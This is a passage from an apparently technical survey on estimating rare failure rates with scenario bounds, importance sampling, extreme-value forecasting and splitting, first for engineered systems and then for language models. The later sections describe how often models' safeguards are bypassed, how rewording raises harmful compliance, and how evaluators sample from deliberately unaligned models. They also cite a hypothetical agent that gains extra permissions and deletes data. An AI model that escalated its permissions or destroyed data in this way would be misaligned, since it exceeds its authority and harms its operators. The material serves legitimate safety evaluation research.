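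The guarantee still depends on the others. Let ε be the share of future approaches that the engineers are willing to see exceed c. The true share is larger than ε only if all N sampled approaches missed the most demanding share ε, which happens with probability

(1 − ε)^N.

For ε = 0.1% and N = 4,603, this is 1%, the same as for 4,603 tests with no failures. Every approach counts because each one could have needed more than c. If the engineers had simulated only the approach they expected to be hardest, they might have chosen the same c, but they could not have said how often real approaches would exceed it.

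Most designs have more than one number to choose. If there are d of them and the problem is convex, at most d samples are active. The probability that the design fails in more than a share ε of cases is then at most

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With ten numbers to choose, the engineers need about 18,800 samples for the same 0.1% and 99% confidence. The number of inputs to the system does not appear in the formula. But as with a clean record, the samples must be independent and come from the distribution that the guarantee names, so the engineers can't choose to draw most of them near the constraints.

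*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach to train a neural network V as a safety certificate for systems with random disturbances. V must be zero or above everywhere, at most 1 at the starting states and at least β at the unsafe states, and it must fall on average until the system reaches its goal. If V meets these conditions, the probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/β, or 99% when β = 100.

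One method proves the conditions cell by cell and is practical up to about five dimensions. The scenario method adjusts only the weights in the network's last layer, which makes the problem convex, and it works up to at least ten dimensions. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set that has low probability under the sampling distribution, and it guarantees nothing inside that set. The bound of 1 − 1/β assumes that the conditions hold at every state, so even a small exception can invalidate it.

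### Sampling the whole permitted region

In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked a learned controller using samples from all the states it might start in. The original controller plans five steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again, which takes about 2 milliseconds per step. To make this faster, they trained a neural network on six million examples to imitate the plans in about 0.03 milliseconds. They tested the network on a simulated unstable system with two state variables.

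They proved that a run stays within its limits if the network's plans never differ from the original controller's by more than 0.00026. To estimate how often the network meets this condition, they drew 100,000 starting states independently and uniformly from the feasible region, the states from which the original controller can find a plan. The network met the condition in 90.95% of the runs. With 99.999% confidence, the true share of runs that meet it is at least 90.47%.

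Yu and colleagues then ran the network from 500,000 random feasible starting states and found no actual violations. Every run settled at its target. They take this as a sign that their theoretical guarantee is conservative. The formula for a clean record shows, at the same 99.999% confidence, that at most 0.0023% of runs violate a limit. The bound from the proof alone is looser, at 9.5%, because a run can exceed the permitted error and still be safe.

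The uniform samples also covered the states near the limits, and one run came within 0.000015 of a limit on the state. Yu and colleagues separately ran the network from three corners of the feasible region, where it also succeeded. Even if those states had been chosen at random, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

The bound of 0.0023% applies to starting states spread uniformly over the feasible region of this simulated system. It would provide very little information about a machine that usually started in a corner making up 0.001% of the region, because only about five of the 500,000 starting states would have fallen there.

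## Turning stress tests into a failure rate by importance sampling

Stress tests differ from ordinary use even more than uniform samples do, because evaluators choose them to provoke failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. In each run, a program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

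When the errors were drawn at random from the assumed noise distribution, the truck did not collide in any of 2,000 runs. Under adaptive stress testing, it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. A generative search, the kind of method that found most of the lunar lander's known failures, produced collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs. All three tests used the same planner, but only the random runs support a claim about its failure rate under the assumed noise. By the rule of three, that rate is at most 0.15% at 95% confidence.

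Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in use from deliberately chosen tests. It weights each failure by how often the input occurs in use relative to how often the evaluators tested it.

### Weighting each failure

Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails at input x and 0 if it passes. Let p(x) be the density of x in the deployment distribution and q(x) its density in the evaluation distribution. The evaluator draws N tests independently from q and calculates

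P̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The importance weight of an input x is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in use and q(x) is its probability in testing. If a tester samples an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate P. Each input comes up in the tests with density q(x), so the average is

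∫ I(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · p(x) dx = P.

The two factors of q cancel only where q is above zero, so the evaluation distribution must be positive wherever failures occur in use. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) state the same condition in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. If the evaluators of the braking system had run all 1,000 tests between 10 and 20 m, the estimate would always be zero, whatever weights they used.

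The evaluator also has to know both densities. A tester who picks scenarios by intuition has no q to divide by. Warner and colleagues based p on a requirement that limits how inaccurate the sensor may be, rather than on the measured noise of a real sensor. A failure rate calculated from that p would describe a sensor that only just meets the requirement, and they expect a better sensor to be at least as safe.

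### The braking tests, reweighted

Drivers switch the brakes on at gaps spread evenly between 30 and 80 m, so p is 1/50, or 0.02 per metre, in that range. A tenth of the tests are spread evenly between 20 and 100 m, so q is 0.1/80, or 0.00125 per metre. Each test between 30 and 80 m therefore has a weight of 0.02/0.00125 = 16. All other tests, including the 900 at short gaps, have a weight of zero.

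If one test hits the fault, the estimated failure rate is 16/1,000, or 1.6%, compared with a true rate of 1%. Two hits give 3.2%, and no hits give zero. There is a 53% chance of no hits, a 34% chance of one and a 13% chance of two or more. The estimate averages exactly 1% over all these outcomes, but the evaluators run the tests only once, and they are more likely than not to get zero.

When the estimate is zero, the evaluators can still calculate an upper bound. On average, about 62 of the 1,000 tests fall between 30 and 80 m, and they are spread evenly there, just like real use. The evaluators therefore have the equivalent of 62 clean tests from real use, which bound the failure rate at

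1 − 0.05^(1/62) = 4.7%

with 95% confidence. When they ignored the difference between the tests and real use, the same record seemed to support a bound of 0.3%.

### Variance and the ideal test distribution

The variance of the estimate shows how much it would change from one set of tests to another. It is the average of (I · w)² over the tests, minus P², divided by N. One factor of q cancels as before, which leaves

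Var(P̂) = (1/N) · [∫ I(x) · p(x) · w(x) dx − P²].

Only the weights at failing inputs affect the variance of the estimate. If the tests are drawn directly from use, every weight is 1 and the variance is P(1 − P)/N. For 1,000 such tests of the brakes, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. The evaluators' actual tests have a weight of 16 at the fault, which raises the standard deviation to 1.3 points, more than the failure rate. They would need about 16,000 of these tests to match the precision of 1,000 drawn from use.

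Weights below 1 at the failures have the opposite effect. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, give the ideal evaluation distribution:

q*(x) = I(x) · p(x) / P.

The distribution q* draws only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test then has a weight equal to the failure rate P, so a single test gives P exactly. For the brakes, q* spreads the tests evenly over the half metre from 52.0 to 52.5 m. Its density there is 2 per metre, compared with 0.02 per metre in use, so each test has a weight of 0.02/2 = 1%. In practice, an evaluator can only approximate q*, because constructing it would require already knowing all the failing inputs.

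Evaluators often summarise the weights by the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the braking tests, the effective sample size is (62 × 16)² / (62 × 16²) = 62. Helal and Elvira (2025) use an equivalent formula in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* to detect when a few samples carry most of the weight.

The formula for effective sample size doesn't use the test results, so it can understate or overstate how informative the tests are. With the ideal distribution it gives only N, even though one test is enough for an exact answer. If the evaluator spread all 1,000 tests between 30 and 40 m, every test would have a weight of 0.2 and the effective sample size would be 1,000, yet no test could reach the fault. She could notice this mistake from the average weight, which should be about 1 when the tests cover all of real use but is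 0.2 here because they cover only a fifth of it. But an efficient evaluation distribution is designed to leave out most safe inputs, so its average weight is usually low too, and she can't tell from the average whether she has left out only safe inputs.

### Mixing in tests from ordinary use

Evaluators can protect themselves by drawing some tests from the deployment distribution. Let s be the distribution they favour because they expect failures there, and α the share of tests they draw from it. The evaluation distribution becomes

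q(x) = α · s(x) + (1 − α) · p(x).

Since q is always at least (1 − α) · p, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the tests come from use, the largest possible weight is 2.

Suppose the brake evaluators draw 500 tests from use and keep the old proportions for the other 500. The chance that every test misses the fault falls from 53% to about 0.5%. The importance weight between 30 and 80 m falls from 16 to 1.9, and about 531 tests are now in that range. If all of them pass, the failure rate is at most 0.56% with 95% confidence. The evaluators still have 450 tests at short gaps.

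They could gain more if they knew about the sensor switch near 52 m. Suppose they draw half the tests from use and spread the other half between 50 and 55 m. A failure in that range then has a weight of 0.18, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.13 percentage points. They would need about 5,800 tests drawn only from use to get the same precision.

If they guess wrong and spread the second half between 30 and 35 m, they still have a 99.3% chance of finding the fault. Because no weight exceeds 2, the variance is also never much more than twice that of plain sampling, so at worst their estimate is about as precise as plain sampling with half as many tests.

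### Dominating points

Choosing s is easier when failures occur only under unusual conditions. Engineers often model quantities such as sensor errors with a normal distribution, whose density falls with distance from the mean. If failures require large errors, the most probable input in a failure region usually lies on the region's boundary, at the point closest to ordinary conditions.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, base their method on such points, which they call dominant or dominating points. For a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, a set of points dominates the failing inputs if every failing x has at least one point a in the set with

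(a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0,

and if removing any point from the set would break this rule. When the inputs are independent and equally variable, the rule means that x lies on the far side of a plane through a, at right angles to the line from m to a. Each dominating point accounts for the failures beyond its own plane.

Suppose a system's input, x, is normally distributed in use with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when x is 4 or more. It fails in about 0.003% of cases. If an evaluator draws 1,000 tests from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, about half of them fail, and a failure at x = 4 has a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Her estimate of the failure rate has a standard deviation of about 7% of the true rate. She would need about seven million tests drawn from the distribution in use for the same precision.

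Concentrating tests near the constraint boundary is therefore an efficient way to measure a rare failure rate, provided the tests surround the right points. This argument depends on failures becoming less likely further from ordinary conditions. It does not help with the braking fault, which lies in the middle of ordinary use, where all gaps are equally likely.

### Missing a failure region

Now suppose the system also fails when x is −4 or less, which doubles the true rate. The evaluator doesn't know this and still centres her tests on 4. The estimate remains unbiased in theory, because q is positive everywhere. But only about one test in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ has an x of −4 or less, and a failure there has a weight of at least 26 billion. No such failure appears in any realistic set of tests, so the evaluator reports half the true rate, with an apparent error of about 7%.

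If the second region began at −3, it would cause about 43 times as many failures as the region she found. Her 1,000 tests would almost certainly miss it too, so the estimate would be about 2% of the true rate.

Arief and colleagues prove that this can happen for two such regions at any large enough distance. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error the evaluator calculates from her samples can stay reasonable. She can avoid the problem by centring some tests on every dominating point. With half her tests around 4 and half around −4, she would estimate the full rate, again with a standard deviation of about 7%.

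Kruse and colleagues compared two established methods that gradually move the evaluation distribution towards failures, using three simulated systems: a wheeled robot, a racing car and an F-16 fighter that pulls out of a dive automatically. Averaged across repeated trials, the estimates of the failure rate were 91% to 92% too low for the robot, about 95% to 96% too low for the car and almost 100% too low for the F-16. The standard deviation between trials was never more than 1.8 percentage points, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the error.

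To search in a simpler space, the researchers then trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that can run in both directions, to convert the complicated distribution of simulation outcomes into a normal one. They searched the normal distribution and used the model to convert the results back. The estimates were now only 4% to 5% too low for the car, but they were 46% to 50% too high for the robot and still 61% to 66% too low for the F-16. Some of this error may come from approximating the failure regions by ellipsoids.

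The F-16 result also shows that importance sampling can do worse than sampling directly from the original distribution. The better of the two new versions used 400,000 samples on average to estimate a failure rate of 0.43%. The same number of direct samples would typically have given an error of about 2% of that rate.

### Learning the whole failure set

Arief and colleagues proposed in 2020 to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, to avoid missing a dominating point. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first tests inputs spread over a wide area and trains a neural network to separate failures from passes. It then enlarges the predicted failure set until it contains every true failure. An optimisation program finds the most probable point in the enlarged set, excludes everything beyond a plane through that point, and repeats the search until none of the set remains. The evaluator draws samples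 around all the points found and uses them to estimate the probability that an input from the deployment distribution falls in the enlarged set. Because the set contains every true failure, this probability can't be lower than the failure rate.

The enlargement step relies on orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that increasing any input never turns a failure into a pass. If a test passes, every input with equal or lower values is then also safe, so the program can leave those inputs out of the failure set. The braking fault breaks this assumption because the system fails at 52.2 m but passes at 51 and 53 m. After a pass at 53 m, the program would wrongly leave the failures around 52.2 m out of the failure set.

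An upper bound can be too loose for choosing between two similar products. Arief, Cen and colleagues later gave up the bound for a closer estimate with Deep IS, a method described in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. They use the neural network only to choose test inputs, then run the real system on them and weight the failures that occur. If the network has missed a region where the system fails, the estimate can again be too low.

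They compared both methods with plain sampling on a classifier for images of traffic signs. They added random noise to each image's 1,024 pixels. The classifier made a mistake in about 0.09% of cases at the higher noise level and in a few cases per million at the lower level.

| Noise per pixel (standard deviation) | Method | Samples for a 10% relative error | Estimate relative to plain sampling |
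|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Plain sampling | 90,239 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | Deep IS | 44,204 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 10.02 |
| 0.2 | Plain sampling | 18,181,798 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | Deep IS | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | Deep-PrAE | 118,370 | 14.26 |

Deep IS saved few samples when mistakes were fairly common, but needed 43 times fewer when they were rare. Deep-PrAE needed even fewer, though its bounds were 10 and 14 times as high as the plain estimates.

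The failure set had far more than 100 dominating points, but the researchers used only the first 100, which took 72 hours to find. The missing points evidently contributed little in this experiment. The researchers could confirm this because they had the plain estimate for comparison. An evaluator would not have that estimate for a system that can't practically be tested millions of times.

### Searching for several failure regions

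Other methods find the failure regions gradually. They run a batch of tests drawn from a broad evaluation distribution, move the distribution towards the tests with the smallest safety margins, and repeat. The distribution is usually a mixture of several bell-shaped components so that different components can settle on different failure regions, though in practice they may all settle on the same one.

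Gao and Karniadakis tested an established version of this procedure on an artificial problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. In the hardest setting, the average of 50 estimates differed from the true rate by 24%, although the estimates varied by only 7% from run to run. Doubling the number of components from three to six increased the error to 31%.

The paper's own method, Safe-ICE, starts with 20 components and removes the redundant ones. It also starts with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme inputs much more often than a normal one does. Its average estimate was 8% away from the true rate, and its estimates varied by 15%. An evaluator who judged the two methods only by how well their runs agreed would have preferred the less accurate one. Safe-ICE reduces the share of heavy-tailed samples to almost nothing by the final round, so it lacks the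 permanent protection of a mixture with the deployment distribution.

Helal and Elvira used a problem with four failure regions. In two of them, the most probable boundary point is 43% as likely as in the other two, but these less probable regions together still account for about 40% of all failures. An evaluator who centred her tests only on the two most probable points would therefore risk missing a large part of the failure rate.

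Their method moves several components towards failure at once and keeps them apart by assigning each sample to the component most likely to have produced it. With four components and 200 samples per component in each round, it found all four regions, with a typical error of 4.5%. An older method found only two, with a typical error of 453%. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so some of the older method's estimates must have been far too high. A single failure with a very large weight can cause this.

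The new method's error still depended on the number of components, rising to 34% with two instead of four. On another problem with many scattered regions, the older method was more accurate when both had only 50 samples per component. All these comparisons used mathematical formulas that were fast enough to evaluate ten billion times, so the true failure rate was known.

Both 2025 methods follow the safety margin, so they would have the same difficulty with the braking fault as a falsification program.

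### A guarantee for a finite number of tests

An evaluation distribution gives only an estimate, even if it reaches every failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) turns the estimate into a statistical certificate. Engineers begin with a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe. They want to know how often a more realistic simulation started from that set violates the requirement.

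A search like the one for the runway detector first looks for a smaller set where failures seem likely. The engineers then draw N new tests from a mixture of that set and the deployment distribution, so that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). Let V be the variance of the weighted results. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

P̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

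The square-root term accounts for the variation the engineers observe. The last term accounts for failures with large weights that may be missing from the sample, and the engineers can calculate it only because the mixture limits those weights. The bound holds even if the search missed a failure region, since the draws from the deployment distribution can still reach it.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows another one. In the simplified model, the car could brake at 8 m/s², but in the more realistic simulation it could brake at only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a thin strip near the edge of the supposedly safe set, and their true rate was 0.845%. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for plain sampling. This faster rate can't last indefinitely, because many tests in the mixture still pass.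 V therefore never reaches zero, and with enough tests the square-root term becomes the larger one.

The second system, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, had to stay between two heights. Only 15% of the tests came from the suspected failure set, which did not contain all the failures. With a million tests and a β of one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the plain bound was 1.43%. The true failure rate was about 1.37%.

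The guaranteed bound is loose when there are few tests. If the evaluators of the brakes draw half their 1,000 tests from use and all the tests pass, the formula gives a bound of 1.7% at 95% confidence. They could get a tighter bound of 0.6% by ignoring the weights and counting only the 500 tests from use. Even if they know about the sensor switch and put the other half between 50 and 55 m, they need about 100,000 tests before the weighted bound is as tight as the one from plain sampling, with both at about 1.05%.

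## Estimating rare failures of language models

Engineers can steer brake tests towards failure because each run shows how close the brakes came to failing. But when a language model declines to help a burglar, the evaluator learns only that it declined. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how often users get past a model's safeguards, and note that there is no natural measure of how close a model came to such a failure.

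Distances between inputs are also hard to define. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word but ask for very different things, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a Lipschitz radius, and testing "near the boundary" needs a definition that doesn't depend on such a distance.

### Borderline requests and judge scores

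Some testers collect borderline requests, which a careful person might hesitate to answer, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. They use these to measure how often a model refuses acceptable requests and answers unacceptable ones. But a request is borderline because people find it hard to classify, and the model's behaviour may instead change among requests that people find easy to classify.

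Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how much the wording of a request affects how often a model gives a harmful answer. They had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without adding tricks to elicit compliance. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, it complied in about one in a million answers. When they asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it complied in 19% of answers. That was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, and most of the others changed the rate less. Still, if rewording a request can change the rate by a factor of 200,000, finding no harmful answers to a borderline request is weak evidence even about other wordings of that request.

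It is weaker still as evidence about ordinary requests. Angell and colleagues also tested how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless questions. They chose 20 leading questions for each fault because typical harmless questions produce either one too rarely for them to check by plain sampling. The rates they measured therefore apply to leading questions. They suggest building a model of ordinary users and estimating the rates for the questions it generates, but leave that to later work.

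Testers can also use a judge, a second model that reads each answer and scores how harmful it is. In Angell and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, the judge gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as a failure. Testers could treat the gap between an answer's score and 0.75 as its margin. But if the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, it may give it a score of 0, as far from the threshold as possible. A search guided by the scores would then move away from the failure, just as a search near a pedestrian detector's decision boundary misses the images that the detector confidently misclassifies.

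A few failures do have a natural margin. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study answers that run far too long and waste computing time. They measure length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the margin is the permitted length minus the actual length.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A language model usually chooses each token at random, giving likelier tokens a higher chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability, r(x), as the probability that an answer to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. If p(x) is how often the prompt occurs in use, the failure rate in use is

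P = Σ p(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts x.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 can mean that one prompt in 100,000 always produces the failure, or that every prompt produces it once in 100,000 answers. An evaluator who takes one answer to each of N prompts drawn from real use gets the same bound on the overall failure rate P in both cases. If she takes thousands of answers to a few prompts, she can measure a small failure rate r(x) for each prompt x, but she has still tested only a few prompts and so has little evidence about new ones.

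Testing one answer per prompt can miss large differences between models. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. When the models answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama failed at least once on 74% of them and Qwen on 64%.

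### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger set of prompts than they test. An evaluator with 1,000 test prompts measures r(x) for each, looks at how the largest values grow with the number of prompts, and assumes that they keep growing in the same way.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest value is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). The method assumes that, for large n,

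−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the evaluator fits to the ten highest values. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume a particular one, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is 1.8% and the tenth highest is 0.034%. Their negative logarithms are about 4 and 8, so each tenfold increase in n halves the negative logarithm of the highest value. It would be 2 at 10,000 prompts and 1 at 100,000, an elicitation probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. The evaluator can therefore forecast that 100,000 prompts in use will include one that elicits the failure more than a third of the time. If she had taken only one answer to each test prompt,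 she would probably have seen no failures.

The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled. If the highest value had been 0.7% instead of 1.8%, a curve through the same two ranks would give 14% at 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average.

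Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up 34% of the forecasts. When the researchers instead fitted a bell curve to the transformed values of all the test prompts, 72% of the forecasts were too low. The riskiest prompts in a sample therefore predicted even riskier ones better than typical prompts did. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

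These estimates assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool. They did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model, though they acknowledge that both can happen.

Even without such a change, the method can't forecast a kind of failure that doesn't affect the ten highest values. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the failure. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 90% of the time. When that happens, the evaluator fits her curve to other prompts and gets the same forecast as for a model without the fault, although 100,000 prompts in use would trigger the failure about ten times.

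Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their rewritten requests. If a share F of prompts have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They measured F on 30% of the rewrites and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every new prompt was another wording of a request they had already tested.

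### Sampling from a less safe model

For a single prompt, evaluators can use importance sampling by drawing answers from a less safe version of the model, which fails more often. They weight each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If they have access to the model's internals, they can calculate both probabilities by multiplying the answer's token probabilities.

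Angell and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, failure estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. But they left out requests for which the 10,000 plain answers contained no failure, so the comparison does not check the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a failure probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

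They also mix the less safe model with the real one, as in the defensive mixtures of the previous section, but at every token. If the real model makes up half of the mixture, no token can have a weight above 2. A 100-token answer can still have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so the mixture gives no useful limit on how much one unseen answer could add to the estimate.

The less safe model may also fail in different ways from the real one. Suppose the real model gives harmful answers of type A once in 100,000 answers and of type B equally often, while the less safe model gives type A half the time and type B once in ten million answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the less safe model, about 500 will be type A, and their weights will give an estimate of one in 100,000, which is half the true combined rate. The sample will almost certainly contain no type B answers. If one does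 appear, its weight of 100 will raise the estimate to about 10%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They divide the variance of an estimate μ from N answers into two parts:

Var = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is how often the less safe model fails, and D measures how much its mixture of failures differs from the real model's. In the example, r is about 0.5, so the first part is tiny, but D is about 1.25 million. Searching only for ways to make failures common can therefore make the estimate worse.

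The method adjusts the less safe model step by step, using a signal that indicates progress towards failure and a penalty for concentrating on too few kinds of failure. The signal doesn't have to define the failure exactly. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could reward delete commands. Some of the runs will be harmless, which wastes samples, but the evaluator can discard them. Missing one way of failing is a bigger problem, because the adjusted model may then hardly ever fail in that way.

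Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation needed to adjust the model. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. Both models tested, GPT-2 from 2019 and Gemma-2, were small by current standards, and many of the events were artificial, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

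An evaluator can check the weights for signs of trouble, but only for answers she has sampled. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

### Extrapolating from where failures are common

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to avoid the weights altogether. Their main example is a version of the model Qwen3-8B given extra training to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 answers typically contains no failures, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate but does not show whether the training made the failure rarer.

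ALE uses a family of versions of the model, arranged along a scale α. The trained model is at −1, the model before the extra training is at 0, and failures become more common at higher settings. A preliminary scan measures how much the answers change along the scale, without checking which of them fail. The program uses this scan to pick a setting where failures should be common but not close to 100%. The evaluator then draws about 1,000 answers at that setting and checks each one.

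The share of failures gives the failure rate at that setting. To extrapolate, she also needs to know how fast the rate changes with α, and she can calculate this from the same failures. Suppose one failing answer has a probability of 3% that is growing at a relative rate of 2 per unit of α, and the only other failing answer has a probability of 1% that is growing at a rate of 1. The total grows at (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/4, or 1.75 per unit. In general, the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate is the average growth rate of the failing answers, and the models' token probabilities give the growth rate of each one. The estimate at any other setting β is then

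ln P(β) = ln P(α) + (β − α) · s.

In the paper's illustration, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. The trained model is 5.5 units away from that point. Its estimated failure rate would be about 1.8 in 100,000 if the slope were 1.6, but only a third of that if the slope were 1.8, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate considerably.

The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts that took far more samples, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The tests covered one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and included only cases where the direct count had found at least five failures.

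Reichherzer and colleagues also used importance sampling to reweight the same answers. In 12 of the 41 cases, the model had to write a whole function, which it could get wrong in several ways. For these cases, they calculated coverage, meaning the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among ALE's sampled failures. The table shows six of the 12 cases and gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count.

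| Failure rate by direct count | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting the same answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Reweighting was closer than extrapolation to the direct count when coverage was 90% or more. With little or no coverage, extrapolation did better, and reweighting could be nearly 80 times too low or 11 times too high. An evaluator can't use coverage to choose between the two methods, because calculating it requires the direct count she is trying to avoid.

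Extrapolation came close in two cases where ALE had sampled none of the failures in the direct count, but it can't do so reliably. It assumes that the overall failure rate keeps following the slope measured where failures are common. Suppose the model also has a fault, unaffected by the extra training, that causes one answer in 10,000 to fail at every setting. Where 12% of answers fail, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no example of this fault, so the slope will not reflect it. The extrapolated rate could then be 1.8 in 100,000 when the true rate is nearly 12 in 100,000.

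### Chaining conditional probabilities

Splitting methods reach a rare failure in stages. The evaluator runs a first set of tests, keeps the tenth that came closest to failing, and generates new tests similar to those. She then keeps the closest tenth of the new set, and so on. If F₁ to Fₘ are the successive stages and Fₘ is failure itself, then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Five stages, each with a probability of one tenth, give a failure rate of one in 100,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating such a rate to within 10% takes about ten million plain tests, but only about 100,000 if the estimate is made in stages.

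The method saves tests only if its score rises as inputs get closer to failure. Suppose the faulty band in the braking system were only half a millimetre wide, so that the system failed in one use in 100,000. The first 1,000 tests would almost certainly miss the band. The tenth of those tests scored as closest to failure would be the ones with gaps between 30 and 35 m, where the margin is smallest, so the later stages would search there instead of at 52 m, where the fault is.

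Eshra and colleagues score each answer by its length or repetitiveness. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers and vary them. The method needs as few as 200 answers in total and no access to the model's internals. They define a distribution of prompts by using a separate language model to turn random numbers into text. Changing the separate model changes the prompts and the failure rates, so they describe the results as "controlled reference measures", suitable for comparing models but not for estimating how often the failure occurs in use.

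For harmful answers, where no such score exists, Wang and colleagues build one from examples. They take the internal representations that a judge model forms of known failures and of normal conversations, and score each new conversation by how close it lies to the failures. Splitting gives the probability P(A) that a conversation falls in a region A near them. Some conversations in A are harmless and some failures lie outside it, so the researchers correct the result:

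P(failure) = P(A) · precision / recall,

where precision is the share of conversations in A that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that lie in A. If 0.2% of conversations fall in A, precision is 90% and recall is 60%, the failure rate is 0.3%.

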